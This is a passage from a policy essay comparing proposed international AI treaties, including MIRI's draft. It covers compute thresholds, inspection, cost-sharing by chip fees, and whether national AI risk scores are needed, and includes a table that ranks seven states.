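The facility rule helps enforce the training limit. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could hardly complete a banned run without using a cluster that inspectors monitored. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

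MIRI's proposed treaty names the United States and China because of their power rather than a score. They would govern by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), training runs between the two thresholds would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The two states would also set the scale for dividing the budget between themselves. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, has the same training limits but different institutions. Its council has 15 members, and all parties pay on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling. The choice of who governs and who pays therefore made no difference to the limits on training.

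*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also bases duties on activity, but would not ban training outright. Development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Compute doesn't have to be an exact measure of danger, because it only determines who is audited, and what happens next depends on the findings.

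A framework convention gives states vague duties at first and leaves it to later protocols to make them specific, so drafters could postpone the argument over which states should have heavier duties. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They prefer a hybrid that includes firm obligations from the start on matters where states already agree.

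Their example of a hybrid is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for transport but left liability to a later protocol. That protocol was adopted in 1999 but had not entered into force 25 years later. If an AI treaty also left compensation for later, its compensation rules might never take effect.

Framework conventions also create duties that a state must meet whatever other states do. Such duties work well enough for reporting incidents or supervising companies, but poorly for restraint in a race, where neither leading power is likely to stop unless the other does. Limits on training probably belong in a protocol that takes effect only when both powers have joined.

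Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the second part of their Just Security article, adds that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. These constraints also apply to activities. Each state gains from the other's restraint, so the argument for mutual restraint doesn't depend on which has contributed more to the danger. It does require verification, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draw lessons from past cooperation about what the two countries could verify and the limits of doing so.

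Only a few proposals distinguish between states in general. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would vary obligations with a country's level of development, and Trager and colleagues would certify whole jurisdictions. None of the proposals uses a national score for AI risk.

### Seven states under six measures

The table uses figures given in earlier sections. A dash means that those figures don't show where a state belongs.

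| State | Training compute | Chips on its territory | Notable models, 2025 | Strongest model | Open-weight models | Control of chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | 1st (72–75%) | 1st (50) | 1st | High | High (design) |
| China | High | 2nd (10–15%) | 2nd (30) | About 7 months behind | High | Low |
| South Korea | Low | — | 3rd (5) | — | — | High (memory) |
| United Kingdom | Low | — | Joint 4th (1) | — | — | Low |
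| France | Low | — | Joint 4th (1) | — | — | Low |
| Netherlands | Low | — | None listed | — | — | High (lithography) |
| United Arab Emirates | Low | — | None listed | — | — | Low |

The chip percentages combine Epoch AI's count of known clusters in May 2025 with its count based on customs records. The open-weight column uses downloads and Epoch's cyber index.

Only the United States is in the top tier under every measure, and China is in the top tier under every measure except supply. A treaty that based all its duties on supply would therefore put the Netherlands above China, which would be reasonable for export licensing but absurd for limits on training. South Korea also moves between tiers, and its five notable models keep it out of the bottom tier on one measure besides supply.

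France scores low on every measure that has a figure, but half of its row is blank. The French company Mistral publishes open-weight models, and nobody has measured France's share of the risk from them. Britain's placement is even less certain, because it could move into the top tier for its strongest model if a treaty assigned Google DeepMind to the country of its headquarters.

The most important gap is in the Emirates' row, since most of TRG's figure was for unbuilt data centres. Any large data centre would be enough for a treaty body to decide that the Emirates should admit inspectors, but the body would need a count of operating chips to decide how many to send.

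### Whether uniform duties make a national score unnecessary

If a treaty puts the same duty on every large training run and every large data centre, each state's burden automatically depends on how many it has. A state with 50 large data centres, for example, has to open all 50 to inspectors. Nobody has to add up different kinds of risk, choose a starting year or decide how to divide the danger of an AI race among states.

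Attribution is also easier when duties overlap. If three states all have a duty to stop the same illegal training run, nobody has to work out each state's share of it. Two of them can also still act if the third does nothing.

Uniform duties also make sense because the danger can come from anywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. That could be a state with a low score today, and a treaty that had exempted it would have to bring it in just as it was catching up.

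The same rule can still affect states very differently. MIRI's draft would let people go on using existing models, including some larger than anyone would be allowed to train afterwards. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit for new models. American and Chinese companies could keep their existing models, but a French or Emirati developer could not train an equivalent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn a similar complaint, because it lets five states keep weapons that it denies to everyone else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also have a drawback for the United States, which would give up its lead.

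A fixed limit also becomes weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, or by a factor of 81 over four years. To stop the same models after four years, the ban would have to start at about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, close to where monitoring starts now, and the limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the lower limit could cover some of them. This is why the draft restricts research, and that restriction is the most troubling part of the approach. Uniform duties avoid the need to measure states, but they require much more control over what people do inside them.

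A treaty needs some number for each state to divide shared costs such as an inspectorate's budget, because rules about training runs don't settle who pays. Defenders of a national score can point to this need, but a treaty can meet it without measuring any state's contribution to AI risk. One version of MIRI's draft leaves the scale for dividing costs to the United States and China, and the other uses the UN's.

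Funding could also be based on activity. If inspections cost $1 billion a year and the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, an annual fee of $50 for each would cover the cost, at less than 0.2% of the price of an H100. If 72% of the chips are in the United States, operators there would pay $720 million, and no official would need to calculate a risk score for the country. The fee would be roughly proportional to benefit, since companies buy chips to make money. States would argue about it much less than about their percentage share of global catastrophic risk, though owners would have a new reason to hide chips.

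The reply is stronger for compensation, because uniform duties are meant to prevent harm and do nothing for people who have already suffered it. None of the 15 articles in MIRI's draft is about compensation. But a court or claims commission would need evidence about a particular event, so a yearly national score would be of little use. At most, a score could help set each state's payments into a fund for harm whose cause nobody could trace, and a fee on compute would do that too.

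National figures can also help determine when a treaty takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised states responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states that hold a set share of chips. On the customs-based figures, American membership would be necessary if that share were above 28%, but Chinese membership would be necessary only if it were above 90%, or above 95% if China really has only 5% of the chips. Drafters who want both countries in the treaty would do better to name them as required members.
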